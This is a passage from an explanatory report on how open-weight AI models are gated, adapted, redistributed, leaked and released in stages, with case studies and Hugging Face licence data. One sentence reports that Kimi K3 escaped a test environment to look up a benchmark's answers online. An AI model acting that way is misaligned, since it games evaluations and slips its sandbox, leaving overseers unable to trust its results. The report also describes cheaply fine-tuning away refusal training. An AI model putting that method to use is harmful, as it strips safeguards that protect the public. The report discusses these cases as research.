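One of these is FLUX.1-dev, a model with 12 billion weights that generates images from text descriptions. Its download page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, ranks it second in quality only to the company's own FLUX.1 [pro]. By July 2026 Hugging Face counted 42,609 adapters for it, as shown on the page for one of them, derekl35's *LoRA for FLUX.1-dev*, which makes pictures look as if they were made of yarn. Quantized copies, which contain the whole model at lower precision, seem to be much rarer. The undated page for one of them, labuji's *FLUX.1-dev-gguf*, shows a count of 72.

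An adapter for FLUX.1-dev is a compact weight difference, and people choose this form because it needs little training data and is small enough to share easily. The style adapter in *art lora flux1 dev* was trained on 19 captioned images. The base model's main file is 23.8 GB, so if all 42,609 fine-tuners had published complete merged models instead, they would have uploaded about a million gigabytes. Someone who wanted to try ten styles would have had to download 238 GB.

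The number of adapters is a better indication of how easy they are to make than of how much people use them. The yarn adapter had four downloads in the month before July 2026, even though it comes from a blog post about fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev on consumer hardware.

### What happens when a user loads an adapter

Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure for language models. An adapter comes as a folder with the trained numbers in one file and a short configuration file beside it. The configuration file has a field called base_model_name_or_path. When a user gives the software the name of an adapter, the software does the following:

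1. It finds the configuration file and reads the name of the base model.
2. It loads that base model, downloading it from Hugging Face if necessary.
3. It loads the adapter on top.

One line of code starts all of this, whereas Vicuna users in 2023 had to carry out each step themselves.

If the base is gated, the second step needs permission. The user must first log in to Hugging Face in a browser and request access on the base model's page, because Hugging Face doesn't accept requests any other way. A script must then supply a token, a string of characters that identifies the user's account. If the account lacks approval, the site refuses the download and the program stops with an error.

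Adapters for image models are loaded slightly differently. In derekl35's instructions, the user's own code names and loads FLUX.1-dev, then adds the adapter. Two more commands merge the adapter into the base, and another saves the merged model to disk. derekl35 suggests merging for people who always want the same style, because it can make generation slightly faster.

This arrangement sends users to the official copy by default. For a developer who wants a list of users and a record that they accepted the terms, this is an improvement on 2023, when some set-up guides pointed people to unofficial copies of LLaMA.

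But the default is easy to change. The field that names the base is plain text, and it can instead hold the path to a folder on the user's own disk. Unlike the 2023 instructions for Alpaca and OpenAssistant, the procedure Hugging Face describes includes no test of whether the user has the right base. The guide even suggests loading large base models at 8-bit or 4-bit precision to save memory, which slightly changes most of the weights. Software that accepts such a base can't require an exact official copy, so any unofficial copy will work.

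The same guide describes an option to train certain layers in full alongside the low-rank matrices. A fine-tuner can choose, for example, the output layer of a language model, which turns the model's internal numbers into a choice of words. The software saves those layers whole, so the published adapter contains a slightly altered piece of the gated model.

### Who gets through

The gate on FLUX.1-dev is minimal. A visitor logs in, agrees to share contact information and clicks "Agree" to accept the non-commercial licence and the acceptable-use policy. The notice describes the repository as "publicly accessible" and mentions no review, so Black Forest Labs appears to approve requests automatically. Anyone with an email address can probably download the model immediately.

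When a model's access requests are approved manually, Hugging Face doesn't let a rejected user apply again from the same account. This explains posts such as hallowheart's in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*. Meta had refused hallowheart access to SAM 3 or SAM 3.1, models that pick out objects in images. In the post, hallowheart claims affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology, describes the purpose as non-commercial research on robots that handle objects, and asks whether Meta needs more information.

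Meta rejects some people who request access to its gated models, including some who explain who they are and what they want. It is less clear that this would stop someone determined. Hugging Face grants access to individual accounts, not to whole organisations, so a rejected applicant's colleague can apply separately, and the applicant can apply again under another name.

Even with manual approval, Hugging Face lets developers accept or reject requests with a script, so no person has to read the applications. A developer can put a form on its own website, ask for each applicant's Hugging Face username and have a program approve those who meet its conditions. In its documentation, Hugging Face gives the first release of Llama 2 as an example of handling requests elsewhere, since users had to apply on a Meta website. It also suggests this method for companies that want to charge for access.

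According to Hugging Face, developers commonly use gates to give people early access to research models before a wider release. Such a gate only has to work for a few weeks or months.

### Why avoiding the gate can be lawful

Meta's 2023 licence gave no clear permission to people who got LLaMA from a re-upload. The licence for FLUX.1-dev closes this gap.

Much of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* closely resembles Meta's 2023 agreement, including the list of forbidden purposes. But Black Forest Labs added a clause that lets anyone distribute copies of the model, or of derivatives they have made, for non-commercial purposes. They must include the licence, display a copyright notice and specify that recipients' rights "shall be directly granted by Company". The recipient therefore gets a licence from Black Forest Labs without visiting the official page.

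At least one person has used this freedom to upload a copy without the gate. ChuckMcSneed, in *FLUX.1 [dev]*, describes the upload as "for those who don't want to make a throwaway account". Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of this copy, but it lists four Spaces (small applications hosted on the site) that use it. If the copy keeps the original file layout, a user of the yarn adapter would only have to replace "black-forest-labs" with "ChuckMcSneed" in the base model's name to switch to this copy.

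Black Forest Labs could raise two objections. The first is that its licence forbids users to circumvent "any security or protection used by Company" in connection with the model, and the company might say that the gate is such a protection. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the licence, which defines distribution as making a copy available "by any means" and doesn't ask distributors to set up their own gate. The second, better objection is that the licence forbids transferring the model to people on government sanctions lists, and someone who posts a copy for everyone can't check who downloads it. However, a gate that asks only for contact information and a click does little to check this either.

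The company can also end anyone's licence by giving notice. It could do this to a re-uploader, who would then have to stop distributing the model. But people who had already downloaded the re-uploaded copy would hold their own licences from Black Forest Labs. The company would have to notify them separately, and without a gate on that copy it would not know who they were.

These terms appear to come from an early version of the licence. SceneWorks' *flux1-dev-mlx*, a repackaged copy of the model, lists version 1.1.1 as the applicable version. The right to redistribute probably still applies, since Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License* for a later model, FLUX.2-klein-9B, has almost the same clause.

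Black Forest Labs defines a derivative as any modified version of the model, any "work based on" it or any other derivative work. This probably includes adapters, whether or not they are derivative works under copyright law. A fine-tuner may publish a merged model on the same conditions as an adapter, so publishing only the adapter offers no extra legal safety.

Meta's licences have also allowed redistribution since Llama 2. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public documents about Meta's 2025 models, lists the conditions of the latest licence. A distributor must include the agreement and an attribution notice and display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who distributes a model made with Llama must also put "Llama" at the start of its name. None of these conditions requires a gate, and Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, publishes ungated copies of Llama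 models. When Meta rejected one user's request for Llama 3.2, somebody suggested trying Unsloth's copies.

This route is lawful only for people the licence covers. Meta's terms for the multimodal Llama 4 models, which accept images as well as text, give no rights to individuals who live in the European Union or companies based there. This restriction does not apply to people who only use a product that contains the model. A developer in Paris who downloads an ungated copy has no licence, and would have to rely on the argument that none is needed because copyright does not protect weights.

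A gate would not enforce this rule accurately. Hugging Face offers an optional block on EU internet addresses, but it would stop an American developer visiting Paris, whom the licence covers, and admit a Parisian visiting New York, whom the licence does not cover.

Redistribution also depends on people passing on the terms, and they often seem not to. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that licences on Hugging Face tend to drift from restrictive to open as people build new models from old ones.

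### Gates on models that anyone may use

Some developers gate models that they are happy for anyone to have. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models from a group of Swiss institutions, with 8 and 70 billion weights. The group releases them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but gates the download so that it has a record of each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and can send updates to the people who deploy the models.

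Being able to contact users is a modest but sensible aim. If the developers find a fault, they can tell everyone who downloaded the model from the official page. That includes adapter users, as long as their software downloads the base model from that page.

The gate is much weaker at binding people to the policy. The policy is separate from the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not require people who redistribute the model to pass the policy on, so someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy of Apertus has accepted the licence at most.

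Xu and colleagues did not rely on the gate for safety. They assumed that anyone with the weights could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Before release, they made versions with the refusals removed, tested how useful these were for dangerous purposes, and gave outside evaluators access to them. They write that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited capability. That defence applies to every copy, wherever a user got it, but will weaken if later versions become more capable.

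Black Forest Labs also gates FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of its image model released under Apache 2.0. According to the instructions in *art lora flux1 dev*, users must accept the licence and supply a token for it, as they must for FLUX.1-dev.

A gate can also impose a condition that the licence lacks. Prov-GigaPath, a model for analysing images of tissue, has an Apache 2.0 licence, but according to *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), its access form limits users to research. A company that gets the model from somebody else has only the licence, which allows it to build a product. The restriction therefore falls on those who request the model from the developer, much as Meta's rules did after LLaMA leaked.

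### How much a gate still withholds

The number of gated models doesn't show how many people gates keep out. *Economies of Open Intelligence* recorded whether a gate required a username and email address, something more, or nothing, but not whether the developer ever refused anyone. So the gate on FLUX.1-dev, which apparently admits everybody, could be in the same category as the one that stopped hallowheart.

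Still, gates are common in at least one field. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* reports that 51.1% of 45 health models were ungated, so 22 were gated. Gates and restrictive licences tended to go together. For example, seven of the eight models with terms written by their own developers were gated, as were all four under CC BY-NC-ND, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. The share could be quite different in other fields, because developers of health models have unusual reasons to worry about patients' data and clinical misuse.

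Many people go through a gate even when they could avoid it. The official copy of FLUX.1-dev had 619,718 downloads in a month in mid-2026, compared with 290 for labuji's quantized copy. Labuji's copy is one of many, so its count does not show how popular re-uploads are in general. An older version of the download page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1-dev*, listed 1,076,308 monthly downloads for the official copy in October 2024. Some users may have since moved to unofficial copies, and others have surely moved to newer image models, but download counts cannot separate the two.

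A person who is refused one model can often use another instead. Google, for example, set its own conditions for earlier Gemma models but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Tests by Xu and colleagues suggest that a user may lose little by switching. They compared Llama 3.3, a gated Meta model with 70 billion weights, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which anyone can download without applying. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 scored 94.1% at a length of about 128,000 tokens, and Llama 3.3 scored 56.6%. Llama did slightly better at calling other software correctly, with 71.6% against 69.1%. The gap on RULER may partly reflect age, since Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, but any gated model will fall behind newer ones if its developer doesn't keep replacing it.

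Adapters make this kind of substitution harder. Someone who only wants pictures can choose from many image models, but someone who wants to use one of the 42,609 adapters made for FLUX.1-dev needs that model or a close relative. Each new adapter gives people another reason to obtain the base model, and most of them will find the official page first. This dependence is not very strong, because anyone with the original 19 training images can make a similar adapter for a different model. Users who have only the finished adapter still need the original base or a close relative.

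Few people who publish adapters for FLUX.1-dev or Llama can be doing so to satisfy a licence, since they could also lawfully publish merged models. The four health models, however, are under CC BY-NC-ND, which lets people share exact copies for non-commercial purposes but forbids them to share modified versions. Somebody who fine-tunes one of these models is in nearly the same position as Stanford was with Alpaca. They cannot safely publish the merged weights, and may be able to release their work only as an adapter, if a court would agree that the adapter is not itself a modified version.

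## Staged access: WizardLM 2, Miqu, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Apple's adapters

Staged access is the release of a model in steps, each of which expands who has access or how much access they have. A developer lets a few people use the model, watches what happens and opens it to everyone later if nothing goes wrong.

The case for it is that a developer can always publish weights later but can never take them back. Waiting is worthwhile if

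p × H > C

where p is the chance that the extra time reveals a fault serious enough to stop the release, H is the harm this would avoid, and C is the cost of the delay. With p at 5%, a two-week wait makes sense if the harm is more than twenty times the cost of losing two weeks. But p falls to zero if nobody looks for faults, if finding them takes longer than two weeks, or if the developer intends to publish regardless.

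OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February and larger ones in May and August. It released the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after it had looked for misuse of the others and found no strong evidence. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published a replication of the largest version, so withholding it restricted access less than OpenAI had intended. The four versions had weight matrices of different dimensions, so OpenAI could not have released each version as a weight difference from the previous one.

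A developer can release a base model and a fine-tuned version of it on separate schedules. It could publish the weight difference to everyone on the first day and give people access to the base in batches. Anyone could save the difference, but only people with access to the base could run the fine-tuned model. The risk is that if the base leaks, anyone who gets it can use any difference they saved, including those the developer has since withdrawn.

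This extra stage exists only while somebody still withholds the base, which was true in just one of these four cases:

| Case | Base model | Who had the complete model at first | Who had it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 2 | Mixtral 8x22B, openly available | Anyone, for a few hours | Anyone, from re-uploads |
| Miqu | Llama 2, widely available | Mistral and a few customers | Anyone, from a leak |
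| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3, openly available | Moonshot, for 12 days | Anyone, from Moonshot |
| Adapters for Apple's on-device model | Apple's own, behind a gate | Apple and approved developers | The same, until Apple ended support |

### WizardLM 2: a few hours in public

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM 2, a family of language models, and deleted it within hours. The team said on X that it had "accidentally missed" a safety test. According to a news report relayed by Slashdot, Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, and the board tests whether the model will produce harmful content, such as violent or disturbing material. Microsoft therefore had a private stage before release, but the team skipped it.

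By then several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet. OctoAI, which ran models for paying customers, had put the largest version on its service just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI left it up as an "experimental" model and published its own toxicity test results, but it ran those tests after the release and had no power to recall the copies.

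Microsoft AI's model card for the largest version, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, survives in re-uploads. It lists the base model as Mixtral-8x22B-v0.1, an open model from the French company Mistral. The family also included versions with 7 and 70 billion weights, which were probably based on Mistral 7B and the largest Llama 2, since the sizes match.

The WizardLM team had released its first model as a weight difference in 2023 to comply with LLaMA's licence. Doing so again would not have made WizardLM 2 easier to withdraw. The difference would have taken up 282 GB (141 billion weights at two bytes each), as much as the model itself. Anyone who saved the difference during those few hours could have downloaded Mixtral and added the two together to get WizardLM 2.

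A gate on Mixtral would hardly have helped either, because Mistral would have controlled it and had no obvious reason to restrict access to its own model over a test that a team at Microsoft had missed. A fine-tuner who wants to stage access with a weight difference must control the base model or have an agreement with the company that does.

Microsoft could have made the mistake reversible by offering WizardLM 2 only through an online service for the first week. It could then have ended everyone's access by switching off the service.

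### Miqu: a leak from a customer

Miqu-1-70B, a model with no known developer, appeared on 4chan in January 2024. In most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, according to The Decoder, and on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was Mistral's. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Only those customers had access to the weights until the employee passed them on, much as somebody with access had done with LLaMA a year earlier.

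Mistral didn't ask for the files to be removed. Mensch described Miqu as an old model, and the leaked copy was quantized, so Mistral still had a better version to itself. A takedown would also have been futile by then.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model. The watermark did not prevent the leak, but it could have shown which customer was the source if Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently. An ordinary gate can't do that. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer.

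Other people soon built on Miqu. One re-upload, miqu-1-70b-sf, converted the weights from low precision back to a standard format, which could not restore the detail lost to quantization but gave fine-tuners a more convenient base. One fine-tuner used it to make Senku 70B and wrote on the page for *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, "My diffs are available under CC-0", a Creative Commons dedication that gives up all rights in a work. The fine-tuner offered only the changes on those terms, presumably because the rest belonged to Mistral, but also uploaded a merged copy containing the leaked weights. The page recommends the separate difference instead, but the reason it gives is "to save bandwidth".

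Another derivative needed no training. According to the page for *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, its maker stacked three overlapping 40-layer blocks from the same re-upload to make a 120-layer model. The page credits Mistral with the "original (unreleased) model" and urges readers to use the company's newer official models.

Giving customers a weight difference from Llama 2 would not have protected Mistral. The employee could have leaked the difference, and Llama 2 was easy to get. To keep control, Mistral would have had to run the model on its own servers and let customers send it requests.

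This kind of access can also leak, but the consequences are easier to reverse. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unapproved group had been using the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor.

 

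David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. But the reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still revoke their access.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: twelve days on Moonshot's servers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 in its own apps and through an API, a service that lets other software send requests to the model. At first, people could use the model but not copy it. The company promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November, and it did so 12 days after the launch.

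That was long enough for some outside testing. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had results within a day or so. Government institutes had used the same kind of interval in July, when Moonshot launched the previous model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of the model's hacking ability, came out after the launch but before the weights. During either interval, Moonshot could have blocked suspicious customers, changed the model or postponed releasing the weights.

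It is doubtful how ready Moonshot was to postpone anything, since it announced the date for the weights together with the model. Its main precaution also came earlier. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, then measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
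| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released model was still far better at this than K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomes the comparison but notes that outsiders can't check it because the test is internal. Moonshot argued in its defence that open weights should not advance the limits of what AI can do in hacking, that closed models were still ahead, and that defenders need capable models too.

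Independent evidence on that defence came out on 8 December, 34 days after Moonshot published the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The institute judged that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. This fits Moonshot's account, so a longer wait might not have changed the decision.

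Other problems can also take more than 12 days to appear. Kimi K3 launched in mid-July and drew scrutiny only in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

On 4 November Moonshot lost the ability to monitor or block users who ran Kimi K3.1 Pro elsewhere. Few individuals can run it themselves, because it has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and would take up 1.4 TB even at four bits per weight. Hosting companies have the necessary hardware, though, and Huawei announced support for the model on its own AI systems.

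Moonshot could have published K3.1 Pro as a weight difference, since it made the model by training K3 further. This would not have restricted anyone, because K3's weights were already public, but it might have saved people who had K3 a large download. At one bit per weight, the difference would be about 350 GB. However, one-bit differences work poorly after heavy training, and Moonshot used much more computing for this training than for K3's equivalent stage, so a usable file would probably have to be larger.

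The new release did not disable adapters made for K3 either. Their owners can go on using the old base, which Moonshot can't withdraw.

### Apple: an update that ended the adapters

Apple controls both the base model and the software that runs it. Its on-device language model comes with the operating system on iPhones, iPads and Macs. In version 26 of those systems, outside developers could add adapters to specialise the model for their own apps. Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024) described Apple's own adapters as "effectively a diff against the original model weights".

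According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a developer who wants to train an adapter first joins the Apple Developer Program, accepts the terms of a training toolkit and downloads it. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. The finished adapter takes up about 160 MB. Developers may train and test adapters freely, but need a further permission from Apple, called an entitlement, to put one in a published app.

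The toolkit includes the base model's files because they are needed to train and test adapters. *Training Custom Adapters*, a guide for app developers, describes loading the 13 GB base on a laptop. Apple's base model is therefore gated rather than secret. There seem to be no public reports of anyone extracting it from a device or re-uploading the toolkit's copy. Members of the programme can download the model, so they don't need to extract it, and other people can choose from many freely available models of similar size.

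Apple is much stricter about matching an adapter to its base. Each adapter contains a signature that identifies one version of the base, and the operating system will not load the adapter if its own base has a different signature. In 2025, a new beta version of macOS would not load adapters that developers had just trained. An ordinary weight difference often works on a neighbouring version of its base, with some loss of quality. Apple blocks this, probably to prevent unpredictable answers rather than to keep the base private.

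Developers must train a new adapter for every version of the base model that their users have. Apple advises them to keep the adapters on a server, so that each user downloads only the one that matches their version.

Apple ended the arrangement in 2026. The last toolkit does not work with version 27 of the operating systems, which brought a new generation of base models that Apple built with Google. In the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked about a replacement, and someone evidently on Apple's staff replied that "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Apple did not explain why, but the repeated retraining may have put developers off. Apple now offers developers more access to models on servers. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026), developers with fewer than two million first-time downloads can use Apple's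 server models free, and apps can call Claude or Gemini through the same interface.

Replacing the base disabled all the old adapters on every updated device, wherever people had copied them, which Meta's takedowns could not do. As a safety measure this would be crude, because it disables useful adapters along with harmful ones. It also doesn't affect people who delay the update, or a developer who kept the toolkit and runs the old base on a separate computer.

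### Hosted fine-tuning: the provider keeps both files

A provider can go further and never hand over the difference. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads training examples, the provider trains the model on its own computers, and the customer sends requests to the resulting model by name. OpenAI introduced this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. The provider can store one copy of the base and a small adapter for each customer, but the customer receives neither, so they have no weights to leak or merge.

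This does not make the fine-tuned model safe. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. But a provider can respond by screening the examples, testing each fine-tuned model before switching it on, and deleting any that turn out to be harmful. Nobody could do the same for every copy of a published adapter.

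In return, customers must trust the provider with their training data, and they can't examine the weights to see what the training changed. If the provider retires the base model, the adapter becomes useless, and a customer who wants to continue elsewhere has to start again with only the original training examples.

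## How derivative models spread: evidence from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's public records let researchers count what people usually do with the models they can get, whereas a leak or re-upload shows only that one copy of a restricted model got out. In August 2025 Laufer and colleagues used these records to trace family relationships among 1.86 million models. Others have counted downloads, compared licences and checked the weights to see whether models derive from their declared parents.

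### Family trees

Each model on Hugging Face has a short structured record of details such as its licence, task and creation date. People who upload a derivative can add a tag that names its parent. For example, a tag beginning with "base_model:finetune:" links a fine-tune to the model its maker started from. Laufer and colleagues collected the records through the site's lists, which hold at most 1,000 models each, and then requested each model's documentation page, or model card, separately. They linked each child to its parent to build a set of family trees.

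The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contained 147 models over five generations. The original had 18 direct derivatives, of which 5 were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations. The remaining 128 models all descended from two of the fine-tunes.

Anyone can download Granite, so the copies did IBM no harm. If Granite were gated, the 13 quantizations would be 13 more sources of the base model at lower precision, and each uploader would decide whether to gate their copy.

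The researchers counted 191,072 links between fine-tunes and their parents on Hugging Face. In 40,922 of these, about a fifth, the parent was itself a fine-tune. Some chains ran to nearly 40 generations, but in many families most people worked directly from one base. FLUX.1-dev, the gated image model, had more direct derivatives than any other model.

The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. If a developer discovers a fault in a base model after the fast period, most of its derivatives have already been made. Growth may have slowed later because people moved to a newer base, which starts its own tree, so the slowdown probably doesn't mean they lost interest in making derivatives.

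Laufer and colleagues reconstructed these growth curves from the creation dates of models in a single snapshot, so any model deleted by 2025 is missing. Models from before March 2022 all have the same date, because Hugging Face only began recording dates then. The trees also depend on what uploaders declared, so a fine-tune without a parent tag looks like an original model. Families can also look smaller than they are because developers often release several sizes of a model as separate bases, and the census counts each as the start of its own family.

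### What happens to the licence

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. The labels differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000.

Licence changes mostly ran in one direction. Among the 20 most common licences, the researchers found 140 pairs in which one licence changed to the other more often than the reverse. The licences could be ranked so that, in 132 of these pairs, the more frequent change was from the higher-ranked licence to the lower-ranked one. The top eight licences all limit use: Google's terms for Gemma, four versions of Meta's Llama licence, two OpenRAIL licences and a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use, ranked lower. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which lists forbidden uses. But when a derivative of a Gemma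 model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such list.

There are exceptions. Another non-commercial Creative Commons licence and another version of OpenRAIL were among the last eight.

Part of the drift may also reflect where restrictive licences start. Only Google's models and their descendants have any reason to use the Gemma licence, so it nearly always enters a family with the base model, and any change from that label must be to a different one. The ranking therefore shows the direction of label changes, and it would look much the same whether 1% or 50% of Gemma derivatives lost their licence.

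Changing a model's license label doesn't always breach the original license. Moving from MIT to Apache 2.0 is usually harmless. A fine-tuner might also label a model Apache 2.0 and mean only their own contribution, which seems to be what the K2 project did in 2023. But an uploader can keep the label "gemma" and still break the terms by leaving out the agreement. So the 15% figure is a rate of relabelling, and the rate of violation could be higher or lower.

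Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness is another possible explanation. A derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If a card was generated automatically, a wrong licence may be a default that nobody changed.

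Almost 70% of models on Hugging Face have no licence, according to RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026), a survey by an industry analyst firm. Popular models are more likely to have one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that, in a sample of the most downloaded models, those with no documented licence accounted for 31% of downloads in 2025. Any count of licence changes therefore leaves out the many model families in which nobody recorded a licence to begin with.

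Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tracked licences from models into applications. They searched GitHub for projects that load any of 9,112 popular models, checked that each project called the model and didn't just mention it in a comment, and found 136,375. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the model had restrictive terms and the project had a permissive licence. Licences written specially for AI models survived in only 0.4% of cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) puts that survival rate at 4.2%.

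Jewitt and colleagues describe this as systemic non-compliance, which goes too far. A programmer who releases an app under MIT that loads Llama by name has not necessarily relicensed Llama or distributed any of it. As with an adapter, each user's computer fetches the model from Hugging Face, and if that copy is gated, the user still has to go through the gate. The figures better support the conclusion that people who install an app get no warning of the model's terms from the app's licence.

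Some terms are hard to satisfy even for people who read them. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, describe three kinds of problem:

- **Mismatch.** A developer publishes a model under a licence written for software or creative works, whose terms don't fit the ways people reuse models.
- **Proliferation.** Some licences require every derivative to keep the same terms, and people who build on these models ignore the requirement or combine inconsistent versions of it.
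- **Conflict.** The terms of two parents, or of a parent and a child, contradict each other. The Llama 3 licence, for instance, forbids using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Someone who wants to train a different model partly on Llama's answers can't comply with it, whatever the other model's licence permits.

Duan and colleagues give examples of these problems from real repositories, which show that the problems occur but not how often. They also acknowledge the objection that nobody needs to comply with model licences, either because copyright may not cover models or because the user never agreed to the terms. In response, they propose a set of standard licences designed for models. Standard terms would make honest mistakes rarer but would not stop uploaders from picking the wrong label on purpose.

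### Which derivatives people download

A model that nobody downloads does little to weaken a gate. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study written partly by Hugging Face employees, used the company's internal logs to analyze 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. More than a million of the site's 1.88 million models fell below that threshold, and together they accounted for only 2.4% of downloads.

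The logs show who made the downloaded models, but not who downloaded them. Models made by companies fell from 69% of downloads up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models made by individuals with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Much of this increase came from hobbyists who made adapters and other variants of image models after Stable Diffusion was released in 2022.

A newer group of intermediaries specialises in repackaging other developers' models. They convert the models, often to lower precision, so that they run in a particular program or on an ordinary computer. Three of these intermediaries, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Their users get a complete model without visiting the original developer's page, so the developer learns nothing about them. One of the ten most downloaded models of the year to August 2025 was a 4-bit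 repackaging of Llama 3.2, which is gated on Meta's own page.

The types of derivative differ in how often they are made and how often they are used. In a talk on their paper, Duan and colleagues said that fine-tunes make up 50% of the links between models on Hugging Face, adapters 33%, quantizations 10% and merges of several models 4%. But quantized models were downloaded more than adapters in the sample of popular models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They had 12.2% of downloads in 2025, compared with 8.8% for models made with adapters or similar methods. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes downloads of original models, but they suggest that adapters are numerous and typically have few users, while a typical quantized copy has many more.

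The type of derivative matters for control because an adapter's users still need the base model, while a quantized copy's users don't. About a third of the declared derivatives depend on the base, as the weight differences of 2023 did. Nearly all the rest are probably complete models. Most base models have no gate, so publishing a complete model isn't usually a sign that someone is avoiding one. Gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, up from almost nothing in 2022.

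### Deepfake adapters

An adapter can cause harm even though it depends on a base model. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models made to generate pictures of particular real people. Most were on Civitai, a hobbyist site for image models, where uploaders could tag a model "Celebrity". By the end of 2024, this tag was on 34,439 models, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. At least 80% were LoRA adapters.

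The researchers then examined by hand a smaller set of variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, the family that includes FLUX.1-dev. They identified 2,081 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. They found no reference to consent in the model cards they examined. Many uploaders hinted at sexual use through tags or descriptions, although the site's rules forbade sexual or suggestive images of real people. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

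Flux seems to have made the problem worse. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux was released, and by December 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai were deepfakes. The minimal gate on FLUX.1-dev could not have kept out the people who made them. A stricter gate might have slowed them down for a while, but only if it excluded applicants who gave an innocent reason, and did so before anyone re-uploaded the model.

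The hosting sites had more direct control because they could delete the adapters themselves, and Hawkins and colleagues argue that they should have used that control more. A few people were responsible for much of the material. Only 2,804 users had uploaded celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Banning such users would remove many adapters at once, though it wouldn't affect copies that others had saved. Civitai had shown that it could block harmful uploads. It reported stopping 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models that depicted identifiable children in a realistic style.

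The count relies on a tag that uploaders chose, and downloads don't measure how many pictures people made afterwards, or what kind. In the study's hand-checked set, Hugging Face hosted 197 deepfake models and Civitai hosted 1,884, so a census of Hugging Face alone, like that of Laufer and colleagues, would have missed most of them.

### Testing parentage from the weights

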